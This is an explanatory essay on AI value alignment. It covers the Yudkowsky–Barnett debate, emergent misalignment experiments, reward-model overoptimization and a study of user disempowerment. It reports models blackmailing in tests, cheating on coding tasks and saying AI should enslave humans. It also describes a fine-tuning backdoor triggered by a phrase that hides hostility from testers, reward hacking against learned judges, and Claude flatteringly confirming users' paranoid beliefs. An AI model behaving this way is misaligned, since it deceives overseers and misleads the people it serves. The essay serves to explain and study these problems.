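The device also has a regret button, and every goal automatically includes making the user unlikely to press it. A burning beam crushes the man as he reaches for the button, and the outcome counts as a success because he never presses it.

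Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) saw that a machine might learn values instead. Nobody can write down a rule for recognizing cats in photographs, but a program can learn one from labelled examples. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares discussed using a similar method to teach a machine what to value. He didn't expect this to be easy, because human preferences are complex and often contradictory.

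### What GPT-4 changed

By 2023, the language model GPT-4 could give sensible answers to questions like the one about the mother. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues more optimistic.

Barnett's point was that a machine could understand human values and still be useless for finding out what they are, because it might lie or say nothing. He wasn't accusing them of having expected intelligent machines to misunderstand people. GPT-4 usually does answer questions about values, and Barnett thought its judgement was approaching an average person's. Engineers could therefore ask a later model how good any outcome was, and use its answers in place of the description that nobody could write by hand. They would still have to build a machine that aimed for the outcomes the model rated highly.

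Barnett argues that MIRI had expected both tasks to be hard, and cites a 2017 talk by Soares about Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because his instruction left out other things he cared about. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect models in the near future to fail so dramatically at a task like that.

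Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's essay that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. In 2024, he explained that his story was about how much information has to get into a machine's preferences. He chose a device with no mind because the story wasn't about what intelligent machines know. He used 13,333 bits as a stand-in for the true amount, which he put somewhere between a hundred and a billion bits.

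If people could enter those bits by answering yes-or-no questions at ten seconds each, the job would take 37 hours, so the amount of information alone is not much of an obstacle. Yudkowsky's larger argument is that a machine can learn to predict all the answers without adopting the values they describe as its own goals.

One reason to expect this is that false beliefs make a machine less capable, while indifference to people doesn't. A machine that badly misunderstands psychology will probably make mistakes about economics too, but one that doesn't care whether anyone is happy can forecast prices as well as one that does.

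Another participant summarized Barnett's case by saying that the instruction "ask GPT what's good" is very short, so engineers may now have to get only a few bits exactly right. Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. A critic answered that "phone a random stranger and ask what's good" is just as short and solves nothing. Others thought this comparison was unfair, because a stranger would be slower than the machine and wouldn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and share its knowledge.

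That reply is fair as a point about convenience, but the instruction is short only because the model already contains the detail, just as "Do whatever people want" is short because it leaves the detail to people.

Short instructions also help less if bad goals become easier to specify too. Suppose two goals would produce equally good behaviour in training, and each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that the machine learns it. For a machine that knows little, "give people what they want" might take 10,000 bits and "get high ratings" 9,995. For a machine that knows a great deal, they might take 20 and 15. In both cases, the five-bit difference makes the machine 32 times as likely to learn the ratings goal as the other one.

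### Whether the models want anything

A year later, Barnett said he had worded his essay carelessly, and he put more weight on what models do. He pointed out that language models usually do what a user meant and don't take instructions to a literal extreme. This is evidence about how models behave as well as what they know, but it is harder to tell why they behave that way. Claude, for example, stresses healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice, and stresses human agency when discussing AI governance. It might have values that it applies where they are relevant, or it might be predicting what a thoughtful adviser would say.

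Some of Barnett's critics don't think the difference matters much for present models. Vojta Kovarik granted in the same discussion that these models do care about our preferences, but said the problem had always been to make powerful systems care robustly. A system might also care about something else, such as making accurate predictions, or pursue approval when people wanted help. Its good behaviour might break down once it optimized much harder. Kovarik would be more hopeful if developers could build models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without adding filters to block bad requests or answers.

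Another critic asked Yudkowsky what evidence would count against his view, and whether he would change his mind if a model matched the top 1 percent of people at long tasks on a computer, carried out instructions as intended and let people switch it off.

The dispute sharpened after Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book that current training methods give machines alien drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers almost no evidence for this. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer.

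Yudkowsky and Soares listed cases in which models blackmailed someone in a test, cheated on programming tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues point out that people do all of these things, so the cases suggest human drives more than alien ones. They also object that friendly behaviour never seems to count in the models' favour. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without a specific reason. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because models, unlike the colleague, have been repeatedly trained to seem friendly.

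Barnett and colleagues have a better argument about how training works. They think it is more like bringing up a child than like evolution, the comparison Yudkowsky and Soares use. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. Evolution produced creatures that want many things besides descendants, but it can change only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly.

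In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a few humanlike drives wouldn't be enough. A superintelligence might preserve humanity but edit people to suit its tastes, much as people who love nature might edit out the mosquitoes that kill children. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more hopeful that machines with strange motives might be reliable enough to use, even in situations unlike their training. But its author is alarmed that people might have to depend on this with machines smarter than they are.

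### Bad code and bad conduct

One experiment gives each side some support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. The examples contained nothing about politics or ethics.

The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions, the model's rate was about 6 percent. Some of its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans.

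Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the user in the examples said it was for a computer security class. Since the code was equally insecure with or without that explanation, the model seems to have learned what kind of assistant would supply it without a warning. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular phrase. That model became hostile on other subjects only when a request contained the phrase, so a tester who didn't know it would have missed the problem.

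In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in smaller models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers were misaligned, while about 99 percent still made sense.

The same group then looked for a common cause inside the models, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). As a model writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful answers, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference. The result is a direction, *v*, along which the two kinds of answer differ. To remove that direction from a list *h*, one calculates

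h′ = h − (h · v) v

where *v* has length 1 and h · v means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the lists had only two numbers and *v* were (1, 0), then (3, 4) would become (0, 4). A direction taken from one model also suppressed harmful answers in models that had learned from different bad advice. Different kinds of bad training therefore seem to change something that the models share.

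In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI identified an internal feature, associated with toxic characters, that strongly affected whether a model misbehaved. They also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave well again.

Yudkowsky, who hadn't expected Betley's result, wrote on X that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He took it as a sign that models link many good things together, including technical ones like writing secure code. If so, training a model to be good in some ways may make it good in many others, and developers wouldn't have to teach it each value separately.

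The same connection means that a model can lose many values together. Developers who train a model on carelessly chosen programming examples might find that it has become callous towards patients. Yet the values didn't disappear altogether, since about four fifths of the answers were acceptable even on the eight selected questions. OpenAI's model was repaired with a few hundred examples, which suggests that such a loss can be easy to reverse, at least if somebody notices it.

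A single direction can change a model's behavior so much only because the rest of the network already represents what people consider kind, honest or cruel, so it doesn't show that human values are simple. These experiments also don't test the loss of just one value, which is what *Value is Fragile* describes. Betley's model said things that almost anyone would recognize as wrong. The direction that Soligo and colleagues found might not distinguish between two decent people who disagree about how much variety a good life needs.

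The experiment also counts against the simplest version of the claim that you get what you train for, because nobody had trained the model to talk about enslaving people. But its answers resemble a film villain's, which fits Barnett and colleagues' view that the models' faults are human.

### Optimizing against a learned judge

Developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Goodhart's law applies because the language model can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. This can happen even if the reward model, unlike the goals in the theorem about omissions, leaves nothing out.

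Suppose answers are worth between 0 and 10, and a learned model scores them all correctly except for one in 10,000, which is worthless but gets a 20. If the true values are spread evenly, the highest-scoring answer out of ten is worth about 9.1 on average, but the highest-scoring answer out of 100,000 is almost certainly worthless. Being right about nearly every answer therefore offers little protection once the search is wide enough.

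Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for people, so that they could look up the "true" score of any answer, and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. When they selected answers that a smaller model liked, the true score rose at first and then fell. For choosing the best of *n* answers, they fitted the curve

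gain in true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and it grows with *n*. α sets how quickly selection helps at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that benefit. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would be greatest at *d* = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. At *d* = 4, which would take about 24 million answers, selection would do no better than taking the first answer.

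Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's usual answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed that whether this is enough depends on how often the reward model makes enormous mistakes. If the chance of an error falls fast enough as errors get larger, optimizing the reward under a weaker penalty can still produce very good answers. If it falls too slowly, a language model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before. The researchers found that the reward models they tested seemed to have the less dangerous kind of error, but warn that future sources of reward may be different.

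### Disempowerment and a person's own values

A reward model that predicts people's ratings correctly can also go wrong, if people give high ratings to answers that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in conversations with Claude. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a reward model whose training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

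Sharma and colleagues say that a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. Assistants designed to increase people's options use a very different measure, since they count options. One group of users asked Claude for complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. A man who followed such a script might get more dates, and so more options, but Sharma and colleagues would still see a potential for disempowerment, because the messages might not express what he cares about.

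By this definition, losing an ability isn't necessarily disempowering. A sailor who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars hasn't been disempowered, provided she can still act on her values. Following someone else's advice isn't disempowering in itself either, since people may have good reasons to defer.

The researchers applied these ideas to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They couldn't see what users really valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another Claude model rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. About 1,100 conversations, or 0.076 percent, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In many of these, Claude had enthusiastically confirmed what the user already believed, for instance that relatives and intelligence agencies were plotting against them.

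Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. Among conversations that people had rated, it seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kind of user who leaves a rating may have changed.

The ratings are rough. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would pass on every conversation except the severe ones.

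The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and acting in ways that didn't fit their values in 0.018 percent. Some users, for example, sent messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures probably miss many cases, since someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude.

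Regret is useful evidence because Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment depends on what each person values. Suppose two neighbours ask Claude to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest for new housing, and both send the same letter supporting the plan. The letter reflects the values of the first neighbour, who cares most about affordable homes, but not those of the second, who cares most about the forest and was too busy to read the draft carefully. Under the definition, the letter disempowers only the second neighbour, and nobody could tell that from reading it.
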